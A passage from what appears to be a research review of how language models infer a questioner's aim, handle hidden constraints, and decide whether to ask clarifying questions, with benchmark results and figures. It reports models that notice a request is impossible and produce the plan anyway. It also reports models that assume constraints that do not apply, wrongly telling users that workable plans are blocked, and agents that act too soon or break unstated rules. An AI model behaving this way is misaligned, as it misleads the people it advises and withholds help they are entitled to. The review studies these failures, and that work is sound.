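All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. A test without the second version of each question, where the constraint is absent, would therefore have overrated every model and ranked them differently. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint and would have ranked first, but it ranked fourth because it usually applied an absent constraint in 19 of the 100 scenarios.

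Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. The difference is small for the best models, and the 95% confidence intervals of the top four include the raters' score of 0.867. That score overstates how selective people are, because the same raters' agreement determined which scenarios went into the test.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem holds for GPT-5.4, which respected presence constraints in less than half its trials, but not for the four of the ten models that did so in at least 96% of theirs. Training on discussions of the car-wash question may have helped those four. They now mostly make the opposite error, assuming a constraint that doesn't apply. For example, an official may drop a workable tax proposal because a model says it must wait for the customs service, when the service is ready to collect the tax.

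These scenarios are a little artificial. Li and colleagues planned to keep only those that raters scored at least 4 out of 5 for naturalness, but none that met the other criteria scored that high, so they lowered the minimum to 3. Choosing between two options is also easier than giving open-ended advice, where a model has to come up with the alternatives itself.

### Noticing a problem and going ahead anyway

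A model that misses a constraint may lack the relevant knowledge or may have failed to use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) argues that failure to use it is the main cause. The paper calls this problem salience bias, in which prominent details such as prices and distances lead a model to calculate before checking whether the task is possible.

The SaliTrap benchmark has 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, each with about six numbers. In one, a shopper plans to pay for groceries with tokens from an amusement park and asks how much change to expect after a discount. The right response is to say that the supermarket won't accept the tokens, instead of calculating the change. Of 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, responding correctly to 54.8% of the requests, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 scored below 30%. Models did worse on requests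 with more numbers.

These scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues generated many versions of each request, tried them on four models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept those that produced failures. Some of the requests they kept are odd, such as one to carry sand in a funnel that must stay open.

SaliTrap is more useful for separating noticing a problem from acting on it. Many responses pointed out the problem and then produced the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this in 86% of the cases where it recognised the problem, but their calculation leaves out the cases where it did so and declined. With those included, their figures imply about 56% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for Opus 4.7. Clark's account allows for this gap between understanding a request and deciding what to do about it.

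For the responses in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, they also took the impossible premise out of its story and asked the models directly whether it was feasible. The models answered correctly in at least 90% of cases. This suggests that they had the knowledge, but the right answer was always "no", so a model inclined to answer "no" would also have done well.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether a prompt's constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, both open-weight models. But the strength of the probe's signal was only weakly related to how strongly each model favoured the right answer.

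They then copied internal activity from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that left it unstated. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B. The Qwen3-14B result is good evidence that information about the constraint can change that model's decision. The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about whether the models represented the constraint. The scenarios came from HOB, where removing a constraint usually meant changing much of the wording, so the probe may have learned to detect the wording.

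### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car-wash question with a prompt telling it to use STAR, a framework for interview answers that sets out the situation, task, action and result in that order. The model correctly recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. It never did so when given neither STAR nor the facts about the car, but did so six times with the facts alone and 19 times with both. Jo credits the "task" step. In all 17 successes with STAR alone, the model described the task as something to be done with the car, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there.

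Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), it correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials with a ten-line STAR prompt. Jo also tested STAR inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

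Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply began by recommending walking, then worked through STAR and correctly concluded that the car had to be there. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed in many other ways, such as telling the model to speak as a job candidate, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

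Jo also tested only a question where the constraint applies, so the results can't show whether STAR would make a model recommend driving to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues checked for this kind of side effect on CORE-100. They tried three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, and break the goal into steps or resources. Of these 12 comparisons, all specified in advance, only one showed a reliable improvement in selectivity, a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's score when it was told to break down the goal.

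Telling GPT-5.4 to list conditions barely changed its accuracy on real constraints, but made it apply absent ones about five percentage points more often. A fourth instruction, which Li and colleagues analysed separately, told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. This instruction cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, because the model applied absent constraints in about 43% of trials, up from 12%.

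The test's format may have made these instructions less effective. CORE-100 has models answer on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason before writing has to choose before it can list anything. Jo blames this answer-first order for STAR's failure. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before writing, was the only model that any of the three instructions clearly helped.

Telling a model to list conditions can raise its overall score while making it worse on real constraints, and a test without paired prompts may not show the decline. On HOB, the instruction raised the share of the 500 prompts answered correctly in all ten tries from 66% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 51% to 58% for Llama 4 Scout. But Llama's score on real constraints fell from 67% to 57%, so its overall gain came from prompts where the constraint was absent.

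Wu and colleagues raised GLM-5.1's score on SaliTrap from 26% to 57% by telling it to verify that a task was physically possible before answering. The same instruction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 13% to 43%. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so their fixes also need testing on reasonable requests, to see whether the models start objecting to those too.

Models can also apply a constraint that is absent. Li, Krishnan and Padman reported that prompts like these made models do so far more often, but they used another language model to grade the answers. The later work on CORE-100 tested such graders. In cases where the constraint no longer applied, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when it was given a note describing the constraint, but graded all of them correctly without the note. Some of the harm that Li, Krishnan and Padman attributed to prompting may therefore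 be the grader's error.

Stating the constraint in the question works better than any of these prompts. When a clause stated it, all ten models chose correctly in at least 95% of trials, whereas an irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. But this only helps users who know about the constraint and think to mention it, and an official may not know, for example, that the customs service needs a year to prepare.

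### Results on newer models

Opper has since repeated the car-wash question with other sets of models in two undated polls with the same title. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. In *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were for walking. One of the walking votes came from GLM-5, which had chosen driving in eight of Wunderlich's ten runs. Both polls include small models such as GPT-5.4 Mini, so their totals are weak evidence about the best models.

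*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, October 2026) presents a benchmark that is closer to real advice. The researchers wrote 230 requests about matters such as health, money and housing, and collected replies from 18 models. In 130 of the requests, a fact about the user's situation rules out the obvious answer. Some of these requests state the fact, while others leave the model to infer it. The researchers scored whether each reply had enough useful content apart from reassurance and encouragement. Depending on the model, between 0% and 37.7% of replies had too little, and more capable models generally did better.

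This result is encouraging, but it doesn't directly measure missed constraints. A reply with many practical steps can pass even if an overlooked constraint makes them useless. Ariel and Laban scored missed constraints separately.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of December 2026. The newest models with published scores on questions of this kind are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which Wu and colleagues tested only on impossible requests. The latest results from paired tests are from July 2026 and include Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4. Repeating CORE-100 on current models would be fairly easy because a simple program can score the answers, but its scenarios are now public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

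## When a request is unclear, do models answer, guess or ask?

In the tests with impossible requests, models often pointed out the problem and then carried out the request anyway. Similarly, a model can understand an implied meaning but fail to respond to it. If the meaning stays unclear, the model has to choose between guessing and asking.

### Understanding a remark and replying to it

Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, tested how models reply to remarks as well as how they interpret them. They took Hu and colleagues' short stories, in which a character makes an indirect, ironic or figurative remark, and had five open-weight models write the other character's reply. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply was closer to a sample answer that fitted the speaker's real meaning or to one that took the remark literally. The models averaged 50–55%, where guessing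 would score 50%. Their replies to remarks that break Grice's maxims scored below chance, although the models were better at picking the meaning of those remarks from a list.

When the researchers told one model, Mistral-7B, what the speaker meant and what kind of figurative language they had used, its score rose to 75%. Having the model write down the speaker's intention first raised the score only to 60%. Failing to recognise the meaning therefore explains many of the bad replies, but a quarter of the model's replies were still wrong when it was told the meaning.

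Errors by the judge may account for some of that quarter. In one story, Kelly says she plans to read a million books over the summer. The researchers treat "That's quite an ambitious reading list" as a literal-minded reply, but plenty of people would say that. The models also date from the time of Llama 2, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) asked whether people prefer replies that address what a message implies. They wrote 30 messages: ten seeking information, ten seeking guidance (their example is "I don't know how to start this assignment") and ten expressing a feeling.

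- In the first experiment, 51 people and five models sorted the messages by purpose. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human choice on 26 messages, and GPT-3.5 on ten.
- In the second, 84 people rated replies from five models. Each message had two replies, and for one of them the researchers had told the model which purpose the message served. Those replies scored higher for relevance and quality, by between 0.07 and 0.40 points on a five-point scale, depending on the purpose.
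- In the third, 29 people saw pairs of replies side by side and chose the one written with this help 67.6% of the time.

The last figure probably overstates the usual preference, because the ten pairs came from those whose ratings differed by more than two points. The researchers supplied the purpose, so the experiments show that acting on it improves a reply, but not that models can infer it unaided. Mistral-7B sorted only 16 of the 30 messages as people did, yet its replies were among the highest rated, so naming a purpose correctly and writing a good reply seem to be partly separate skills.

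The gap still exists in current models, at least in programming. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. An agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools) first questioned a simulated client. One copy of the agent then answered questions about what the client wanted, while another wrote the software. They tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For 6–8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its software failed to meet it. Some of these failures may have occurred because the programming was hard.

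### How often people leave too much out

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer website over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, a model labelled the conversations and the researchers saw only grouped results. They found friction in 49.7% of conversations, but defined it broadly as anything that impedes or slows a user's progress towards a goal, including hallucinations and things the model can't do.

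| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction (%) |
|---|---|
| The user left something out and the model then misread the request | 42.0 |
| The model alone, mostly through limited capability | 38.6 |
| An underspecified request alone | 18.8 |
| A user with adversarial aims | 0.6 |

Underspecified requests, which leave out something important, contributed to about 61% of the conversations with friction, or 30% of all conversations. Their actual share could be higher, because a model's guess causes no friction if it is right or if the user never notices that it is wrong.

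These figures depend on the model's labels being right. The researchers adjusted their labelling instructions until the model agreed with them on ten sample conversations for each question, but that is weak evidence that it labelled the others accurately. Who caused the friction also depends partly on viewpoint. Taylor's librarians, for example, expected people to ask incomplete questions and thought it was their own job to find out what was missing.

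Users often clarify their requests themselves after a bad answer. They tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction, most often by correcting the model or supplying what was missing. About 62% of these corrections and additions led to clarification, refinement or learning. Rewording the request tended to work less well. People also took more care when more was at stake. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the most trivial ones.

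Conversations may be especially likely to break down when people ask for advice. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health, found more breakdowns when people wanted comparisons or an analysis of their own situation than when they wanted to look something up.

### When is a question worth asking?

A clarifying question takes the user's time, so it should improve the answer enough to justify that time. The sugary-drinks example shows how to work this out. After remembering the budget review, the adviser thought it 57% likely that the official was deciding whether to propose a tax (D1) and 43% likely that she needed a factual reply (D2). The best single answer was the list with revenue and lead times, worth 0.81 on average.

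If the adviser knew which problem she had, they would send that list in D1, where it is worth 0.9, and the bare list in D2, where it is worth 1.0. The expected value would then be:

0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 1.0 = 0.94

Asking is therefore worth 0.94 − 0.81 = 0.13, and the adviser should ask only if the question costs the official less than that. In general:

value of asking = Σ_D P(D | q) · max over r of V(D, r) − max over r of Σ_D P(D | q) · V(D, r)

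The first term is the expected value of the adviser's best response r if they choose it after learning the decision problem D, and the second is the expected value if they choose now. The calculation assumes that the official's reply would identify D. If she might reply "whatever you think is useful", asking is worth less.

Asking helps only in D2, because the adviser would send the fuller list in D1 anyway. The question has a 43% chance of changing the answer, and that change would be worth 0.3.

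Asking is most valuable when the two answers look equally good. Here that happens when D1 is 30% likely, and asking is then worth 0.21. If D1 is 90% likely, asking is worth only 0.03, and the adviser should send the fuller list without asking.

### Answering without waiting for a reply

One alternative to guessing silently or asking is a conditional answer, which covers more than one purpose and labels each part. The adviser could begin with the list of countries and continue, "If you are considering a tax of your own, here is what these raised and how long they took." An official who needs only the list can stop reading after it. Suppose this answer is worth 0.88 in D1 and 0.95 in D2 (invented figures, like the others). Its expected value is 0.91, so asking first would add only 0.03.

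A conditional answer works here because there are only two likely purposes and the answers are short. With a dozen, it would resemble GPT-3's replies that offered the customer every drink in the bar.

Another option is to state an assumption and go on: "I have assumed that you are deciding whether to propose a tax." If the assumption is wrong, the official can say so and get the bare list. Suppose answering a question costs her c and correcting a wrong assumption costs her k. She always pays c if the adviser asks, but pays k only if the assumption is wrong:

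- Asking first is worth 0.94 − c.
- Stating the assumption is worth 0.94 − 0.43k, provided k is below 0.3. (Above that, she would do better to keep the longer list.)

Stating the assumption is therefore better unless correcting it is more than about 2.3 times as much trouble as answering a question. It is probably better for a half-page note with the assumption in its first line, but may not be for a ten-page paper that takes three weeks to write, because she would discover the mistake too late. She also has to notice that the assumption is wrong. Asking first makes most sense when a mistake is hard to undo, for example when the adviser is about to send the note straight to the minister.

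### Learning whom to ask

Whether to ask also depends on how reliably the speaker leaves out only what the listener can infer. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, using a game in which a model builds structures from coloured blocks. Two speakers, Pia and Lisa, each give 20 instructions, 12 of which omit a colour or a number. Pia omits a detail only when it matches the structure just built, so the model can safely fill it in. Lisa's missing details match it only four times out of 12. The model sees what the speaker wanted after each turn, so it can learn whose missing details it can infer this way.

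In one version, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. All three gave lower ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. The difference was 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Their ratings for complete instructions were the same for both speakers.

In the other version, players gained ten points for a correct structure, lost ten for a wrong one and lost five for asking a question. A guess with probability p of being right scores 20p − 10 points on average, while asking and then building correctly scores five, so asking is better when p is below 0.75. A player who knew both speakers would never question Pia and would ask about all 12 of Lisa's incomplete instructions. The last column below is the total score implied by the other figures.

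| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct (%) | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1 | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4 | 225 |
| Ideal player | 0 | 12 | 100 | 340 |

GPT-5.1 lost the most confidence in Lisa but never asked her anything. Gemini made the opposite mistake, asking Pia about nearly every incomplete instruction, and lost so many points for its questions that it finished with fewer than GPT-5.1. Claude made both mistakes, asking Pia many needless questions and not asking about roughly a fifth of Lisa's gaps. A few early questions to Pia would be reasonable, since the model doesn't yet know that she is reliable, but that can't explain asking eight or more.

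People adjusted somewhat better than the three models. The half of participants who asked anything did so in 37% of turns with Lisa and 28% with Pia, even though nobody answered their questions. Someone who has worked with the official for a year will also have learned when to take her short questions at face value. The models had 20 instructions to learn from, but made little use of them when deciding whether to ask.

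### Assistants that act

Most other tests of clarifying questions involve agents, which have to produce a single action or piece of work. These tests usually give no credit for a conditional answer, so they are stricter about guessing than tests of advice would be.

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) simulates a voice assistant in a car, with 58 tools for things like navigation, climate control and email. In 50 of the tasks, the driver's request is ambiguous. Sometimes the assistant can resolve the ambiguity by checking information it already has, such as the driver's stored preferences, and sometimes it has to ask. It fails if it acts too soon and does the wrong thing, or if it asks the driver a question it could have answered itself.

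GPT-5 solved 68% of these tasks at least once in three tries, but only 36% all three times. The best model on CAR-bench's website scored 70% and 46% on the same two measures. So a driver could make the same request three times and get the right response only once or twice. Kirmayr and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to models acting too soon, which may partly reflect training that rewards giving a plausible answer over admitting uncertainty.

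A newer result shows little improvement in consistency. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 with an added program that checks its actions before they take effect. In repeated attempts at only ten tasks with ambiguous requests, the model succeeded at least once on eight (80%) and every time on four (40%).

### Missed questions and needless ones

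CAR-bench's pass rates combine the two errors. A test can separate them by including requests that are clear enough to answer without asking a question, much as the paired tests included car-wash errands that didn't need the car. *When and What to Ask* (2026), for example, describes measuring how often a model asks about vague tasks and how often it answers clear ones directly.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in the same tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each, leaving gaps that an agent could fill only by asking. In one database task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without being told how short a stop has to be. The table shows the share of gaps that each model never asked about and the share of its questions that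 addressed no gap.

| | Database: gaps missed (%) | Database: irrelevant questions (%) | Programming: gaps missed (%) | Programming: irrelevant questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 46 | 65 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 64 | 64 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 46 | 73 | 48 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 45 | 77 | 44 |

All four models therefore asked too little and about the wrong things. They completed 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given every fact, but 5–39% when they had to ask. On the programming tasks, completion fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

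A model failed a task if it missed a single gap, so the completion rates make the models' judgement look worse than the table does. The share of irrelevant questions may also be too high, because an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared each question with a list of the planted gaps and counted sensible questions about anything else as irrelevant.

Some gaps become visible only once work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the database gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. Similarly, while compiling the list of countries, an adviser may find that some tax fruit juice and others don't, and only then realise that the official never said whether juice counts. An adviser who asked all their questions at the start would miss ones like this.

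### What agents do when something is missing

An agent is more likely to ask for missing information if it can't work without it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with complete instructions and on versions that each made one kind of information vague or removed it. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted 48 tasks in four harnesses (the programs that run a model). The table shows average results for the complete instructions and the versions with information removed.

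| What the instructions left out | Finished the task (%) | Kept to the constraints (%) | Did both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| The constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

When the instructions left out the goal, agents usually failed to finish, and some stopped to ask. When the constraints were left out instead, agents finished as often as usual, but every finished task broke a rule. That violation rate is partly built into the test, which enforced prohibitions that the instructions no longer mentioned. It still shows why unstated constraints are dangerous in advice. An official will find out if her adviser doesn't know what to write, but a proposal can look finished even if her department has no power to carry it out.

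Huang and colleagues didn't reply to the agents' questions, but estimated that full replies would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, the estimated rise was only from zero to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about them. The harness also affected how often agents asked for clarification. Averaged over all the unclear versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three.

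Asking more questions doesn't guarantee better results. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions on simulated office tasks. A Claude model asked far less often and more vaguely, but succeeded in 11% of sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. The tasks were evidently hard for both models, and a model that can't do the work will fail even if it asks good questions.

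The Upwork jobs give a clearer measure of how much asking helps, because Li, Wang and colleagues ran the same jobs with and without it. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software for 6% of the jobs when it couldn't question the client, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking thus closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between incomplete and full requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, completed 67% of the jobs after asking. The researchers told every agent to clarify the requirements and set no limit on the number of questions, so the results don't show whether these newer models would ask without being told to, or stop once they had enough information.

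## How does training shape the ability, and what improves it?

How developers train a model partly determines whether it infers a questioner's aim, answers literally or asks a question. Pretraining data is almost all text, and researchers disagree about whether a model can learn anything from text about what people intend.

### Can text alone teach intentions?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that it can't. Their argument has four steps.

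1. A model trained only to predict text has access only to form, meaning the words themselves.
2. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is usually about something outside language.
3. To learn how two things are related, a learner needs evidence of both, and text supplies only the form.
4. So no amount of text can teach the model meaning.

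Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can reply in place of one of them. Then the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never encountered coconuts or catapults, so it can't understand the message. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) spells out the implied comparison, which is that models like GPT-4 have a shallow understanding that more complicated queries should expose.

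Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion by considering where text comes from.

1. People write to achieve something. Their beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention, and the intention leads to the words.
2. The internet as a whole contradicts itself, but a single document mostly comes from one author with fairly consistent beliefs and aims.
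3. The words so far are therefore evidence about the author, and a model that infers what the author believes and wants can better predict the next word.
4. Training rewards better prediction, so it pushes the model to represent these beliefs and aims, and the representations then influence what the model writes.

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of facts, some believed another, and some believed both. Each of the 10,000 articles had one unnamed author. After a small network had learned to predict the articles, a simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. Setting that state to the average for the first type made the network write that type's facts 89% of the time.

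The same two kinds of evidence would support Andreas's argument in real models: researchers should be able to read an intention from a model's internal activity, and changing that activity should change what the model writes. Andreas cites a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of new reviews. Recognizing a positive review is much simpler than working out why an official is asking about sugary drinks, and Andreas accepts that such experiments cover only narrow aspects of belief and intention.

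If models handled familiar exchanges but failed when the answer depended on how the world works, that would support Bender and Koller's argument. The car-wash errors look a little like this. But models usually answered correctly when asked directly whether an impossible plan was feasible, which the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could not have done.

Later critics mostly question the second step of Bender and Koller's argument. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof convincing under some common definitions of meaning but not others. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that their definition rules out understanding in systems that handle only form, and argues that the octopus test has the same drawbacks as the original Turing test. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the third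 step. It reports that separately trained systems learn to represent the relations between concepts in similar ways, and takes this as evidence that a model can learn meaning without sensory experience. That may answer the point about coconuts, but knowing how concepts relate doesn't reveal what a particular speaker wants.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Andreas agrees that a model never observes an author's state of mind directly, and claims only that the model can infer part of it. For giving advice, the ability to make that partial inference matters more than whether it counts as understanding.

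### What the words leave out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculate how much of a speaker's meaning anyone could recover from an utterance alone. They split the uncertainty about a meaning M, once a listener has the utterance U, into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context C. The second is what the context would clear up. If there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance alone has a ceiling:

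p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) ÷ log(|M| − 1)

Here H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose the official's question fits four purposes equally well. The uncertainty is then 2 bits, and no listener can be right more than 25% of the time. If knowing about the budget review makes one purpose 85% likely and each of the others 5%, the uncertainty falls to 0.85 bits and the ceiling rises to 85%. (These figures are invented.)

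Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on text without its context learn impoverished representations of what speakers intend. Their theorem supports this for an utterance taken by itself, and it applies equally to a human adviser who receives an anonymous one-line question. But their "context" includes the earlier conversation, and a prompt can contain that, along with the official's job and the date. The theorem doesn't show that a model trained on text would fail to use such information. It also covers only a single message in one direction, so it doesn't account for the adviser's option of asking a clarifying question.

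*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) gives more direct evidence for Andreas's side. In each message, someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either admiration or criticism. Both versions end with the same sentences, and only an earlier clause reveals which the sender wants. A probe identified this almost perfectly from the internal activity of six open-weight models, even with wordings it hadn't been trained on. It scored 99% on two base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. When the sender only hinted at what they wanted, for example by mentioning that the object was a present for their mother, the probe was right 87–95% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier that only counted words.

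Three of the six models often represented the questioner's intention but did not act on it. Qwen2.5-3B gave unrequested feedback to about a third of the people who wanted admiration. When Kwon adjusted the model's internal activity in the direction linked to that wish, its responses matched the wish 98% of the time, up from 65%. But an adjustment that strong could also make the model ignore an explicit request for criticism. Kwon tested one main pair of intentions in models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to the many purposes people can have when they ask for advice.

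### What each stage of training adds

An early test suggested that language models learned very little about implied meaning from pretraining alone. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no. For example, Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?", and he replies, "I have to work." For most models, the researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the ending "which means no" than to "which means yes".

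Without examples in the prompt, the base models scored 51–61%. Guessing would give 50%, and people averaged 86%. Training on conversations didn't help BlenderBot, which scored 53%. Models trained with one instruction per dataset scored 56–61%. Most of those trained with a different instruction for each training example did much better, including OpenAI's text-davinci-001 at 72% and GPT-4 at 82%. GPT-4 reached 86.5% when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning.

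Ruis and colleagues attributed the improvement to the variety of instructions, but they couldn't isolate its effect because the companies had not published their training methods. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the format. One Cohere model's score rose from 60% to 73% after it saw a single example, and examples with random answers worked as well as those with correct ones. GPT-4 beat that model mostly on remarks that need little context, such as those where "some" implies "not all". It was no better on remarks that depend on the situation, which are closer to requests for advice.

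In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) could compare the training stages properly because they used open models saved after each one. When they repeated Ruis's test on newer base models, OLMo-2-7B scored 72% and OLMo-2-32B scored 76%. GPT-3, though several times larger, had scored 58%. Better pretraining had thus brought base models to about the level of text-davinci-001 without any instructions.

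Their own test, AltPrag, uses written explanations instead of yes-or-no answers. Each item has two replies that say much the same thing in different ways. For example, a colleague who is asked "Are you going to the gym?" might say "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations, and three annotators approved 650 of the 1,298 items. Swapping the two replies in each approved item doubled the set to 1,300.

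GPT-4.1 scored each explanation out of ten against the reference. It also compared explanations from different stages directly. The table shows how often it preferred the explanation from the later stage.

| Model | Instruction training preferred to pretraining alone (%) | Preference training preferred to instruction training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 80.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.4 | 76.9 |
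| OLMo-2-32B | 43.2 | 92.3 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.3 | 90.4 |

Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about six out of ten, and models after preference training generally scored eight or more. Some base models may have scored low because they explained the intention poorly, even when they had inferred it. Preference training teaches models to write answers that judges like, so some of the gains may come from style. Human ratings of a sample agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's, but polished writing can sway people too. Together with Kwon's probes, these results suggest that pretraining supplies much of the ability to infer intentions, and that later training mainly makes models better at using it.

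### Why preference training can discourage questions

Preference training may improve a model's explanations but also make it less likely to ask what someone wants. Raters usually compare single replies, and a clarifying question isn't useful until the user answers it, so a complete-looking answer is easier to reward. Raters may also assume a purpose the user didn't state, without noticing, and then prefer the answer that fits it.

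In the sugary-drinks example, asking a question first helped the official more than the best single answer, as long as it was easy to reply. But a rater who sees only the first response is comparing a finished list with a question that hasn't helped yet, and will probably choose the list.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) found that models asked for clarification and otherwise checked understanding less often than people did, and that training on typical preference data reduced these checks further.

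Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed a remedy in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They simulated the user's next turn and the model's answer to it, then judged the model's first reply by the quality of that answer. A clarifying question can then earn a reward if it leads to a better answer. The method depends on realistic simulated users. If they answer every question patiently, training could produce a model that asks too many, so the reward needs to include a penalty for taking up the user's time.

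### Explaining pragmatics in the prompt

Developers can also try to improve a model's inferences without retraining it. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a short summary of either Grice's maxims or relevance theory into the prompt and told the model to reason with it. In relevance theory, listeners look for an interpretation informative enough to be worth the effort of working it out.

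The study used 520 of the multiple-choice items that Hu and colleagues compiled. The controls were irrelevant theories and invented ones, including one in which the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the six models.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | phi-4 | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
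| Answer only | 84.2 | 78.1 | 71.7 | 62.1 |
| Think step by step | 87.7 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 59.2 |
| Summary of Grice | 94.0 | 87.7 | 79.6 | 65.6 |
| Summary of relevance theory | 93.5 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 60.4 |
| Grice's theory by name only | 90.2 | 79.6 | 72.3 | 63.5 |
| Summary of the invented distance theory | 86.9 | 67.8 | 71.2 | 55.4 |
| Distance theory by name only | 90.0 | 80.4 | 66.0 | 58.7 |

Naming Grice's theory helped GPT-4o no more than naming a theory that doesn't exist, so the gain probably had little to do with information about Grice learned in training. The full summary of Grice's theory helped every model and did better than all the controls.

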